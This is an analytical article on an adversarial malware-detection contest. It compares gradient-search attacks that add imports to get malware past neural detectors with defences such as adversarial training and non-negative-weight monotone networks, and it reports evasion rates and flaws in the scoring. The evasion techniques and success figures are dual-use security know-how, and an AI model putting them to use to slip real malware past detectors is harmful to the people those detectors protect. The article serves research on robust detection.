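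The extra searches take a lot of computation. If each run took twelve steps, as in the trace above, topkr's eleven runs would need 132 gradient computations per batch, compared with 50 for rFGSM.

### The team's own tests

Before submitting anything, the team trained five networks, each against a different search, and attacked them with full access to their weights. They used a computer with a 16-core processor and no graphics card. Four networks trained for 50 passes through the data, but the one trained against topkr completed only 30. The table gives the evasion rates in per cent. The last column is calculated from the paper's F1 scores, using the formula for balanced test sets, and does not appear in the paper itself. For each network, the false-positive rates calculated from the five published scores agree to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

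| Trained against | Unaltered | rFGSM | topk | topk+ | topkr | False positives (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 7.2 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 8.6 |
| BGA | 6.3 | 19.9 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 90.8 | 12.0 |
| topk | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 22.2 | 11.4 |
| topk+ | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| topkr | 16.3 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 4.5 |

The networks hardened with the organisers' methods did badly against topkr. On the network trained against BGA, topkr evaded detection 90.8% of the time and rFGSM 19.9%, partly because topkr runs eleven searches and rFGSM runs one. The plain version, without jumps or restarts, is a fairer comparison. It still evaded detection 53.8% of the time on that network, and 42.4% on the one trained against rFGSM, compared with 8.0% for rFGSM. Searching over whole bits in large steps therefore improved evasion considerably on its own.

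However, the table omits the Grosse attack, the strongest of the supplied attacks. In the organisers' 2018 experiment, it was the most effective attack on the network trained against rFGSM, with an evasion rate of 35.0%. That was a different network, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that topk's lead over the best supplied attack was much smaller than its lead over rFGSM. Topk+ and topkr would still have a large lead.

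Networks trained with GRAMS were far more robust. The most effective attack on each was topkr, with evasion rates of 22.2% against the topk network, 16.0% against the topk+ network and 18.2% against the topkr network. These rates are 16.9, 7.9 and 1.9 percentage points higher, respectively, than those for unaltered malware.

The topk network repeats a pattern from 2018. It looked almost fully robust to the search it had trained on, with an evasion rate only 1.1 points above the rate for unaltered malware. Restarts from benign-looking vectors then found evasive versions that topk had missed. Topkr found far fewer evasive versions against the network trained on it, but there may be others that all three searches miss.

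Plain topk has no random element, yet its network resisted every attack in the table better than the rFGSM network did. This also complicates the organisers' explanation that randomised rounding succeeded because it showed the network a greater variety of altered malware. The team did not count the distinct vectors each network received, so topk may have produced plenty of variety as the network changed. Stronger examples may also matter more than varied ones.

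The topkr network also missed 16.3% of unaltered malware, two to three times as much as the others, but raised fewer than half as many false alarms as most of them. Its stability under attack therefore came with a stronger tendency to classify files as benign. In 2018, the network trained against the Grosse attack had nearly the same profile. Topkr's altered malware may have resembled benign files so closely that the network could not learn to flag it without also flagging benign files, and so it missed some malware instead. The shorter training may also be responsible. The team published one network per method and no repeated runs, so the table is not enough to separate these explanations.

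Verwer and colleagues also plotted the altered vectors on a self-organising map, which arranges complex data on a flat grid so that similar items lie close together. The attacks targeted a network trained against topk. All three versions of GRAMS spread their vectors across the whole map, and topkr seemed best at reaching areas deep among the benign files. Very few vectors landed where the network was confident a file was benign. The team warned against drawing firm conclusions from the map.

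### Choosing what to submit

For the attack track, the team chose topkr, which had the highest evasion rate on four of the five networks and trailed topk+ by 1.9 points on the fifth. It was the most effective attack on all three networks trained with GRAMS, which were the hardest targets and a reasonable stand-in for well-prepared opponents. The tests could not measure how the vectors would perform against networks whose weights the team had never seen. ALFA-group had suggested training a robust substitute network and attacking that, but Verwer and colleagues do not identify the network they used to create the final attack file.

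The choice for the defend track was less obvious. Verwer and colleagues entered a network trained against topk+, because it stood up to topkr better than the topk network did. F1 scores, which the organisers had announced as the measure for this track, make the comparison closer:

| Trained against | Lowest F1 | Average F1 over the five columns |
|---|---|---|
| topk | 0.823 | 0.893 |
| topk+ | 0.863 | 0.895 |
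| topkr | 0.878 | 0.885 |

If the strongest attack decided the score, the topkr network would have been the better entry, even with its shorter training. The paper gives no reason for not submitting it. The topk+ network had the lowest evasion rate under the strongest attack and the best average F1, though its average was only negligibly higher than topk's. It also caught about half of the unaltered malware that the topkr network missed, which made it a safer choice if the opponents' attacks were weak. The team then spent more computing time on the network it submitted than on the one it had tested.

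## How did the submitted defences work?

Five trained networks competed in the defend track: GRAMS, RC, AME-AT, NNWC and NNNN. The first three appear to have relied on adversarial training. NNWC and NNNN instead kept every weight at zero or above, a restriction meant to stop added imports from making malware look benign.

Only the GRAMS entry has a full public description. Verwer and colleagues describe the other four in a few sentences, without giving team names, network layouts or training settings. They write that no code or extensive details of the submissions became available.

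### Networks trained on altered malware

For the GRAMS entry, the Delft team ran the organisers' training program with topk+, its search with random jumps, as the inner maximiser.

RC stands for random choice. According to Verwer and colleagues, the choice was between the GRAMS variants and two of the organisers' methods, rFGSM and BGA. This could describe two designs. The team may have trained one network, picking a method at random for each batch, so that the training data contained a mixture of alterations. Or it may have trained a separate network against each method and picked one at random to classify each file. An attacker then couldn't know which network to prepare for, but the expected evasion rate would be the average over the networks, so a weak network would still raise it. Each team submitted a single model file, which fits the first design better but doesn't rule out the second,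 since a team could write its own architecture containing several networks.

RC may also have come from Delft. Building it required the GRAMS variants, which the team had not yet published, and TU Delft refers to the team's "defend-track submissions" in the plural. If RC did come from Delft, the nine entries came from at most seven teams.

The paper describes AME-AT only as using an "attentive mixture of experts"; the AT presumably stands for adversarial training. A mixture of experts contains several smaller networks and a gate that sets the weight of each network's output for each file. In an attentive mixture, the gate computes those weights with an attention mechanism, which compares the input with each expert. The number of experts in AME-AT and the attacks used to train them are unknown.

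An attacker can target the gate as well as the experts. Suppose one expert puts the probability of malware at 0.9 and another at 0.2, and the gate weights them 80 to 20. The combined probability is 0.76, so the detector flags the file. If added imports shift the weights to 30 and 70 without changing either expert's probability, the combined probability drops to 0.41 and the detector misses the malware.

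### A score that additions cannot lower

The idea behind NNWC and NNNN appeared in several papers the year before the challenge. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) compares a trained network to a list of hand-written rules, some of which have the form "A and B and not C means malware". An attacker who finds such a rule can evade it by adding C.

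For instance, a program that imports functions for writing into another program's memory and starting a thread there may be malware injecting code, or it may be a debugger. It is more likely to be a debugger if it also imports a function for receiving debugging events. A network that learns this has learned a real pattern, but malware authors can exploit it by adding that import to their programs.

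A detector is monotone if its malware score can never fall when a feature is added. Non-negative weights achieve this in a network with a single output. Write the network as

$$h^{(0)}=x,\qquad h^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\big),\qquad s(x)=w^{\top}h^{(L)}+c,$$

where $s(x)$ is the malware score, $L$ is the number of hidden layers, no entry of any $W^{(l)}$ or of $w$ is negative, and the activation $\sigma$ never decreases as its input grows. The common ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, qualifies. Now let $\bar{x}$ be any version of $x$ that the addition-only rule allows, so that $\bar{x}_j\ge x_j$ at every position.

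1. In the first layer, $W^{(1)}\bar{x}-W^{(1)}x=W^{(1)}(\bar{x}-x)$. Neither factor has a negative entry, so the product has none.
2. Both versions receive the same bias, and $\sigma$ preserves the order. Every unit in the first layer is therefore at least as active for $\bar{x}$ as for $x$.
3. The same argument carries the inequality through each later layer and through the output weights, which gives $s(\bar{x})\ge s(x)$.

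The attacker's best choice is therefore to leave the file alone. In the terms of the organisers' training objective,

$$\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)}L(\theta,\bar{x},1)=L(\theta,x,1).$$

The inner maximum, which SLEIPNIR approximates with fifty gradient steps per batch, is now exactly the loss on the unaltered file, so no search is needed. A team can therefore train on unaltered files and still minimise the true worst-case loss among the networks it allows. An attacker who can only add features also cannot raise the evasion rate on a set of malware above its unaltered level, even with access to the network's weights and unlimited computing time.

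The biases may take either sign, and some have to be negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that in a one-layer model the weighted sum of the features can never be below zero, so only a negative bias lets the model call anything benign. A file with no imports then counts as benign, and a file is flagged only if it has enough suspicious imports to overcome the bias. The all-ones vector gets the highest score, so a monotone detector that flags anything must flag that vector too.

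The proof does not limit how much malware the detector misses before any attack. For example, a network that classifies every file as benign is monotone, but its evasion rate is 100% before and after an attack.

The defence also needs non-negative weights in every layer. Fleshman and colleagues restricted every layer in their experiments, but they write that a network qualifies if the inputs and weights of its final layer are non-negative. That condition is too weak, because adding import C can reduce the output of a hidden unit that computes $\max(0,\,x_A-x_C)$ to zero, even though the output is never negative. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested the weaker condition on an Android detector in *More Is Never Less*. A white-box attack still evaded the detector 100% of the time when only the output layer had non-negative weights, but none of their five attacks ever succeeded when every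 layer did.

### The trouble with two outputs

The proof covers a network with one score, but ALFA-group required every entry to end in two output neurons followed by a log-softmax, the function that turns raw outputs into logarithms of probabilities. If $z_m$ is the raw "malicious" output and $z_b$ the raw "benign" one, the probability of malware is

$$p=\frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_m}+e^{z_b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_m-z_b)}},$$

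so only the difference $z_m-z_b$ affects the verdict. With non-negative weights, an added import can raise both outputs. If it raises the benign one more, the malware looks safer than before.

A small invented network shows how the forbidden rule can return. Let A, B and C be 1 if a file has the import and 0 if it doesn't, and let

$$z_m=2\max(0,\,A+B-1),\qquad z_b=1+2C.$$

All the weights are non-negative, and the only negative number is a bias.

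| Imports | $z_m$ | $z_b$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | benign |
| A, B | 2 | 1 | malicious |
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | benign |

This network has learned the rule "A and B and not C means malware" without any negative weights. Fleshman and colleagues cite a general 2015 result by Chorowski and Zurada that a non-negative network trained with a softmax has an equivalent unconstrained network. At the last layer, this is because adding the same constant to a hidden unit's two output weights leaves the difference between the outputs unchanged, so a designer can make any negative weight there positive without changing how any file is classified.

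Earlier models avoided the problem by using one output neuron. A contestant could do the same within the rules by fixing the benign logit $z_b$ at zero, since the two-output softmax then gives the same probability as a single output. A contestant could also require each unit in the last hidden layer to have at least as large a weight to "malicious" as to "benign", which makes the difference between the two logits monotone.

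Verwer and colleagues do not report how either team handled this. They write that the non-negative weights ensured that any addition increased the malicious score. An addition can also leave the score unchanged, and their statement is equally true of $z_m$ in the table above, where the detector fails. The organisers' white-box attacks are better evidence, because they did not change the published evasion rate of either network. A monotone verdict would produce this result, but so could weak attacks.

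### What a monotone detector cannot learn

If the debugger imports A, B and C and some malware imports only A and B, a monotone detector must score the debugger at least as high as the malware. It therefore cannot flag the malware without also flagging the debugger. An unconstrained detector can flag the malware alone, until the malware author adds C and makes the two vectors identical.

The same limit applies to any detector that fully resists additions, with or without non-negative weights. If such a detector flags a file, it still flags that file after any addition, which for yes/no features is the definition of a monotone verdict. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove a broader result, covering other kinds of edits, in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They show that any robust detector is equivalent to some re-coding of the features followed by a monotone detector.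 A network that adversarial training made fully resistant to additions would therefore also have to give up the "not C" rules. A partly hardened network can keep some of these rules and the accuracy they bring, but attackers may then be able to evade it by adding features.

How much a detector loses by being robust depends on how often a benign program contains every feature the detector can read in a piece of malware. Herzog and colleagues measured this on Android apps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 features, this was true of 32% of the malware. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% when the detector could read every feature in the app, so more detail about each file reduces the loss. The challenge fixed the feature set at 22,761 imports, and Verwer and colleagues do not report the corresponding share for its data.

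Non-negative weights can also worsen detection more than monotonicity requires. Each unit in an ordinary network adds up its inputs, so a large benign program with hundreds of imports can accumulate many small increases in its malware score, with nothing to lower it. In the Android experiments, restricting all the weights of a standard network cut its F1 score from 0.375 to 0.131, on test data in which about a tenth of the apps were malicious. Herzog and colleagues then built a monotone detector that uses only the largest contribution from any one feature instead of the sum. On the same 10,000 features it reached 0.369, and the attacks still never evaded it. They also changed the training settings, so the new way of combining features may not explain all of the improvement, but most of the original loss was avoidable.

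Size may have mattered in the same way for the two challenge entries. NNNN was about 200 times larger than NNWC, and Verwer and colleagues suggest that this let it draw a finer boundary between malicious and benign files. A rough calculation supports this explanation. In an ordinary fully connected network, each first-layer unit needs 22,761 weights, one per import, and these make up most of the total. If both entries had this form and "size" means the number of weights, NNNN had roughly 200 times as many first-layer units. If NNNN had 1,000, for example, NNWC would have had about five.

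The number of units limits which combinations of imports a network can detect. The unit $\max(0,\,A+B-1)$ is non-zero only if a file has both imports $A$ and $B$, so the network can flag the pair without treating either import as suspicious on its own. With one such unit for every suspicious combination, a non-negative network can represent any monotone rule. With only a few units, it roughly adds up a fixed penalty for each import, which flags many harmless programs or misses much of the malware.

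### What the 2018 papers found

Kouzemtchenko tested the restriction on Drebin, a collection of 129,013 Android apps of which 5,560 are malicious. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units and one output, and the attack was the original Android one by Grosse and colleagues. The results are in per cent:

| Weights | Evasion under attack | Missed without attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
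| Unrestricted | 96.7 | 6.29 | 0.21 |
| Never negative | 0 | 6.29 | 0.75 |
| Negative weights penalised | 18.86 | 11.15 | 1.71 |

The strict version missed exactly as much unaltered malware as the unrestricted network but raised three and a half times as many false alarms. It also trained for thirty passes through the data, compared with ten for the unrestricted network.

Kouzemtchenko tried to recover the lost accuracy (last row) by penalising negative weights in the training loss instead of forbidding them, hoping the network would keep only the most useful "not C" rules. The best of many settings did worse than the strict version on every measure. This may be because later layers can multiply a small negative weight, which incurs almost no penalty, into a large effect. Two variants designed to address this did not help much.

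Fleshman and colleagues trained their detectors on two million Windows programs and tested them on 80,000. One detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The other gives a weight to each of the most common six-byte sequences. They kept the weights non-negative by setting any that fell below zero back to zero after every training update. Benign files still influence such a model because they help set the bias, which determines how high a file's score must be before the model flags it as malware.

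The attacker appended unused material to the end of malicious files, which got 95.4% of 1,000 files past the ordinary MalConv. Adding the 41 most benign-looking sequences got every file past the sequence model, and the non-negative version stopped the attack entirely. Without an attack, the non-negative constraint lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4% for MalConv and from 95.5% to 91.1% for the sequence model. Nearly all the loss was missed malware, which rose from 2.8% to 11.2% for MalConv and from 1.3% to 11.5% for the sequence model. The same constraint lowered accuracy even more on one of two collections of spam email, from 96.5% to 82.6%.

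Two other groups worked on monotone detectors at about the same time. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, by Incer and colleagues (2018), reports a test on more than a million executables. The monotone detector caught 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the idea to logs of what a program does while it runs, so that harmless-looking activity cannot lower an alarm raised by earlier activity. The contestants could have drawn on this work, but Verwer and colleagues do not say which of these papers, if any, they used.

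### Guaranteed and measured robustness

For a hardened network such as the GRAMS entry, the evidence of robustness is that certain attacks failed. A better search may still find evasive versions, as topkr did against the network trained with topk. Kouzemtchenko found an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. When attacked directly, the distilled networks let through only a few per cent of the altered malware. But when Kouzemtchenko altered the malware against an undefended network and then tested it on a distilled one, 95.3% got through. Evasive versions still existed, but distillation had hidden the gradients that the direct attack needed to find them.

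A gradient attack also finds nothing useful to add against a monotone network, but in this case the proof shows that no addition can help malware evade detection. Verwer and colleagues therefore thought that someone choosing a detector for real use might prefer NNNN to their own entry, even though it classified less well. Microsoft gives the same reason for using monotone models against malware, since an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade detection.

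The guarantee holds only if the attacker's edits add to the detector's input without removing anything. Fleshman and colleagues attacked 1,000 files, and 0.6% got past the non-negative MalConv, although in theory none should have. MalConv pads short files with a special symbol, and because malware in the training data tended to be shorter, the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending bytes to a file replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Random bytes worked just as well as carefully chosen ones.

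Import vectors have no padding, and adding an import to a file's list only turns a zero into a one. But replacing an import can lower a monotone score, because if the program no longer lists the old function, one entry falls to zero as another rises. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who swaps a call that opens files for an equivalent one. The challenge banned such edits, but a malware author who has the program's source code can make them.

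## Which attacks won, and why did most of them fail?

GRAMS won the attack track, with the highest evasion rate of the four entries against every submitted defence. The share of its altered malware that evaded detection ranged from 2.0% against NNNN to 44.3% against AME-AT. Two of the other three entries failed to evade any defence. Against three of the five defences, unaltered malware evaded detection more often than any entry's altered malware did.

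### The other three attacks

ENA stands for elastic-net attack. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, designed the original version for images. It looks for an altered input $\bar{x}$ that fools a network but stays close to the original $x$, by minimising

$$c\,f(\bar{x})+\beta\lVert\bar{x}-x\rVert_1+\lVert\bar{x}-x\rVert_2^2.$$

The function $f$ is low when the network produces the output the attacker wants, and $c$ and $\beta$ are weights that the attacker chooses. The other two terms penalise the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of the squared changes. A change of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first sum but only 0.01 to the second, so the absolute penalty discourages many tiny changes more strongly. Once every change is a whole bit, both sums equal the number of added imports. If the contest entry kept these penalties, they favoured adding few imports, although the rules set no limit.

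The original elastic-net attack optimises each input directly. According to Verwer and colleagues, the contest entry instead trained a generator, a network that produces the alterations for a batch of files. The elastic-net attack was a sensible choice against an unknown opponent, because Chen and colleagues had found that examples built to fool one network often fooled another. On handwritten digits, nearly 99% of the attacks they built on an undefended network also fooled one hardened by defensive distillation, though an earlier attack had already broken distilled networks.

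The Additive GAN Attack (AGA) and GAN with Tips (GwT) both used a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network that produces artificial data trains against a discriminator network that tries to tell different kinds of data apart. AGA's discriminator learned to separate benign from malicious vectors, and its generator could only add imports. Verwer and colleagues write that the generator turned benign data into malicious data, which is presumably a slip, since the attack needed the reverse. GwT's team did not disclose how it had adapted the method.

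GANs had worked well against malware detectors of this type. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017), Hu and Tan gave a generator a malware vector and ten random numbers, and added the features it output to the original vector. They trained the generator against a substitute detector, which learned to imitate the target detector from the target's classifications. Six types of detector caught 92% to 96% of the unaltered test malware but at most 0.2% of the altered versions. Even when the attacker and the detector had different training files, the detectors caught no more than about 2% of the altered versions.

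Contestants could not copy the part of this method that relied on the target's classifications, because they never had access to the target. They also had to work with 22,761 features, compared with 160 in Hu and Tan's experiments.

### The evasion rates

The table gives the evasion rates from Verwer and colleagues in per cent:

| Network attacked | Unaltered | GRAMS | ENA | AGA | GwT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
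| Undefended | 6.9 | 93.9 | 84.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| AME-AT | 5.8 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RC | 6.8 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRAMS defence | 8.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NNWC | 10.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NNNN | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper also has a row for a network trained against rFGSM, but this row looks like a misprint because all but one of its evasion rates are the same as in the AME-AT row.

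Results on the undefended network poorly predicted how attacks would do against the submitted defences. GwT had a perfect score on the undefended network and AGA came second, but neither got any files past a submitted defence. ENA had the lowest score on the undefended network and came second on all five defences. A team that tested its attack only on an undefended network, such as the one in the organisers' kit, could have seen 100% evasion and not known that the attack would fail against the defences.

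### Why two attacks scored zero

A score of exactly zero is surprising, because each defence misses between 5.4% and 10.8% of unaltered malware. AGA and GwT must have changed even the missed files in ways that made them detectable. Verwer and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing an unknown detector has to prepare against a defended model. Otherwise, they write, many altered vectors end up in abnormal regions, for example at the all-ones vector. An undefended network may classify such a vector as benign, but any defended network soon learns to reject it.

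An undefended network can make this mistake because its training data contained nothing like the all-ones vector. Suppose a simple detector adds up one weight per import, and the average weight is −0.001, slightly towards "benign". For a program with 100 imports, this bias hardly matters. If an attacker adds every import on the list, the weights sum to about −23, which could outweigh the evidence that the program is malicious.

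Adversarial training corrects the error. Searches such as rFGSM can add thousands of imports at once, so a network trained against them learns from examples with very many imports that are labelled as malicious. Real benign programs don't have that many imports, so the network can learn to flag such examples without raising more false alarms. A monotone detector rejects the all-ones vector without training on them.

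This explanation fits the zeros well, but Verwer and colleagues do not report how many imports AGA and GwT added or which networks the two teams trained against. They also point out that the result does not show that GANs are unsuitable for the task. A GAN trained against a hardened network might have done much better.

Research on images supports the advice to prepare against a defended model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. They built each attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker controls, and tried it on other models. On a standard set of small photographs, attacks built on undefended surrogates raised the average error rate by 71 percentage points for undefended targets but only 2.5 for defended ones. Attacks built on defended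 surrogates raised the rate for defended targets by 7 to 9 points, depending on the surrogate. The robustness of the defended surrogate made little difference.

### Why additions helped the defenders

NNWC and NNNN used non-negative weights, so adding features should never help malware evade them. About 205 of the 3,800 malware vectors would evade NNNN unaltered, but only about 76 did after GRAMS altered all 3,800. GRAMS cut the evasion rate on NNWC by a similar proportion, from 10.8% to 3.7%.

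The fall on the GRAMS defence, from 8.0% to 4.7%, needs a different explanation because that network is not monotone. Adding imports can help malware evade it, and the Grosse attack, with access to the network's weights, reached 9.7% this way. The submitted vectors probably contained imports that lowered the malware score of the network the team had attacked but not that of the GRAMS network. Adversarial training may also have made the GRAMS network more likely to classify unusual collections of imports as malware, whichever search produced them.

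### From 16.0% to 4.7%

The Delft team had expected topkr, the version of GRAMS it entered in the attack track, to do better against its topk+ network. In the team's earlier tests, topkr evaded a network trained against topk+ 16.0% of the time. In the contest, it evaded the submitted topk+ network only 4.7% of the time. The two networks missed almost the same share of unaltered malware, 8.1% in the tests and 8.0% in the contest, so the alterations raised the evasion rate by 7.9 percentage points in the tests but lowered it by 3.3 points in the contest.

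Verwer and colleagues give two reasons. The attack had access to the target's weights in the test but not in the contest, where the target was unknown. The team had also spent more computing time training the network it submitted. The same team made both entries, so "unknown" presumably means it did not use its final network to prepare the attack file.

Some of the published figures suggest that the lack of access mattered more than the extra training. With full access to the weights, rFGSM evaded the test network 8.5% of the time and the submitted network 9.0%, so the extra training did not make the network harder for rFGSM to evade. But rFGSM is a weak attack on networks like these. Running topkr directly on the submitted network would separate the two causes, but the paper doesn't include that result.

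Attacks do not always lose much of their success when moved between similarly trained networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a company that keeps its real model secret and releases a retrained copy. Attacks built on the copy were less successful against the secret model, but they remained effective. When the attacker trained several copies and looked for alterations that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of a direct attack on the secret model. Topkr followed the gradient of only one network at a time, so the Delft team might have improved its attack by targeting several at once.

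Searching harder on a single surrogate can even make an attack less transferable. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate a Windows malware detector made of 200 decision trees, then used the network to build attacks on the detector. A single-step gradient attack fooled the detector up to 52.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a ten-step attack. They conclude that the ten-step attack fitted the surrogate too closely. But the ten-step attack also made alterations that were about a fifth smaller on average, which could account for some or all of the difference. Topkr ran eleven searches per file and may have had the same problem, but the team submitted only one attack file, so its result can't be compared with that of a shorter search.

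### How unaltered malware would have won

The reported criterion for the attack track was the lowest evasion rate across the submitted defences. On that measure GRAMS beat ENA by 2.0% to 1.6%, a difference of about 15 files. The median and the mean would also have put GRAMS first among the entries, since it led on every defence. Unaltered malware beats GRAMS on the lowest rate and the median, but not on the mean:

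| Evasion rate over the five defences (%) | Unaltered | GRAMS | ENA | AGA and GwT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Median | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 7.4 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

A team could have won by returning the 3,800 vectors unchanged. The rules allowed this because each original vector counted as one of its own permitted versions. Verwer and colleagues cite this as an example of how hard it is to find a good measure for such contests.

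No other submission could have scored higher, provided that NNNN's verdicts really are monotone. Write $E_d(A)$ for the evasion rate of attack file $A$ on defence $d$. Then

$$\min_d E_d(A)\ \le\ E_{\text{NNNN}}(A)\ \le\ E_{\text{NNNN}}(\text{unaltered})=5.4\%.$$

The first inequality holds because the lowest of five rates cannot exceed any one of them. The second holds because adding features cannot help malware evade a monotone detector. Unaltered malware reaches the limit of 5.4% because its rates on the other four defences are higher. Once a team had entered a monotone detector with a low miss rate, skill in finding additions could no longer improve an attack's result under the criterion.

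The rates for altered and unaltered malware may come from different programs. ALFA-group's instructions use separate sets of malware to score defences and attacks, and Verwer and colleagues do not specify whether the figures for unaltered malware came from the defence set or the attack set. Even if they came from the defence set, unaltered malware would almost certainly still have come first, because with 3,800 files from the same collection, chance would normally shift a rate of 5.4% by less than one percentage point.

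The mean is the success rate of an attacker who is equally likely to face any of the five defences. GRAMS more than doubles that rate, from 7.4% for unaltered malware to 16.4%. ENA's small advantage over unaltered malware comes entirely from its results against AME-AT. Without that defence, ENA's mean falls to 3.3%, compared with 7.8% for unaltered malware and 9.4% for GRAMS.

The secret model that the organisers originally announced would have avoided this problem only if adding features could fool it. GRAMS would have won easily against a model like AME-AT, and GwT against an undefended one. If the secret model had resembled NNNN, unaltered malware would have won again.

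### Do attacks transfer between defences?

Earlier research had found that attacks often transfer, meaning that inputs altered to fool one model also fool others. Verwer and colleagues cite *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), by Demontis and colleagues, which studies transfer between several types of classifier on handwritten digits and Android malware. In the contest, Verwer and colleagues write, attacks seemed not to transfer to different defences. They call this good news for malware detection but add that solid conclusions would need further study.

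AME-AT and RC are clear exceptions. GRAMS raised the evasion rate on AME-AT from 5.8% to 44.3% and on RC from 6.8% to 27.2%, without access to either network. The organisers' white-box attacks reached at most 6.3% on AME-AT and 8.5% on RC. Verwer and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain how it fits their claim about transfer. ENA also transferred to AME-AT, with an evasion rate of 29.6%.

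In the other 17 of the 20 pairings, the altered malware did worse than unaltered malware. That seems to favour the claim, but most of those pairings are weak evidence for it:

- Ten involve AGA or GwT, which probably had not been prepared against any defence, so they cannot show whether attacks transfer from one defence to another.
- Four are GRAMS and ENA against the two non-negative networks. If those networks are monotone, no addition could have worked even with full access to the weights.

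Only six pairings remain, with the GRAMS and ENA attacks each tested against the AME-AT, RC and GRAMS defences. The attack succeeded in three and failed in three, and six results are far too few to support any general rule.

The pattern is more likely due to weaknesses in AME-AT and RC that the white-box attacks failed to find than to similarity between defences. RC's training included the GRAMS searches, and the GRAMS defence used topk+, a close relative of the submitted attack. If attacks transferred best between similar defences, the GRAMS defence should have been an easy target, but the GRAMS attack did much better against AME-AT.

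On images, attacks transfer between defended models. Fenaux and colleagues studied models with many different defences. The best attack built on an undefended surrogate raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.6 points, while the best attack built on a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found a stronger effect among networks that had all gone through the same kind of adversarial training. These networks averaged 48.1% accuracy under attacks built on ordinary networks, but 13.2% under attacks built on other adversarially trained networks. Image attackers can change every pixel slightly in either direction, so these figures don't predict how well attacks that add imports would transfer, but they are evidence against a general rule that defences block transferred attacks.

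Testing a defence with attacks from only one surrogate can also miss a weakness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares 60 detectors of AI-generated or manipulated images, using each as a surrogate against the other 59. Transfer depended on the combination of surrogate, attack method and target, and a detector that resisted attacks from one surrogate could be vulnerable to attacks from another. The same may be true of the GRAMS defence, because its 4.7% comes from a single attack file. Vectors prepared on a different hardened network might have got more malware past it.

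## Who won the defend track, and how firm is the result?

The organisers declared two winners in the defend track: GRAMS, the network the Delft team had hardened with its own search, and NNNN, the larger of the two networks with non-negative weights. According to Verwer and colleagues, GRAMS had the highest F1 scores overall, and NNNN shared first place because it resisted evasion so well. TU Delft announced that its team had won both tracks, without mentioning the tie.

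The table gives the F1 scores that Verwer and colleagues published. The organisers supplied the first three attacks, designing rFGSM and BGA themselves and adapting the Grosse attack from earlier research. All three had full access to each network's weights. The attack teams prepared the files used for the last three columns without seeing the networks.

| Defence | Unaltered | rFGSM | BGA | Grosse | GRAMS | ENA | AGA and GwT |
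|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMS | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| NNNN | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.901 | 0.903 | 0.910 |
| NNWC | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.936 |
| RC | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.797 | 0.921 | 0.953 |
| AME-AT | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.670 | 0.778 | 0.949 |

The two winners, GRAMS and NNNN, led on different measures. Under the submitted attacks, the lowest F1 was 0.922 for GRAMS, 0.917 for NNWC and 0.901 for NNNN. NNNN had the lowest evasion rate. The strongest submitted attack got 2.0% of its malware past NNNN, 3.7% past NNWC and 4.7% past GRAMS. NNWC came second on both measures and did not win. If the organisers had added up each network's two ranks, all three would have tied.

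Using these two measures side by side is also questionable. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* recommends combining metrics only if they capture different properties. F1 already accounts for missed malware, so an extra award for a low evasion rate counts missed malware twice but counts false alarms, which were NNNN's weak point, only once.

### Different rules, different winners

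Verwer and colleagues call GRAMS "clearly superior" on the submitted attacks because its lowest F1 score was higher than any other entry's lowest. Other reasonable ranking rules produce different orders. The rankings below are recalculated from the published scores, and "all tests" means unaltered malware, the organisers' three attacks and the four submitted ones.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
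|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest F1, submitted attacks | GRAMS 0.922 | NNWC 0.917 | NNNN 0.901 | RC 0.797 | AME-AT 0.670 |
| Lowest F1, organisers' attacks | AME-AT 0.917 | RC 0.909 | GRAMS 0.895 | NNNN 0.883 | NNWC 0.880 |
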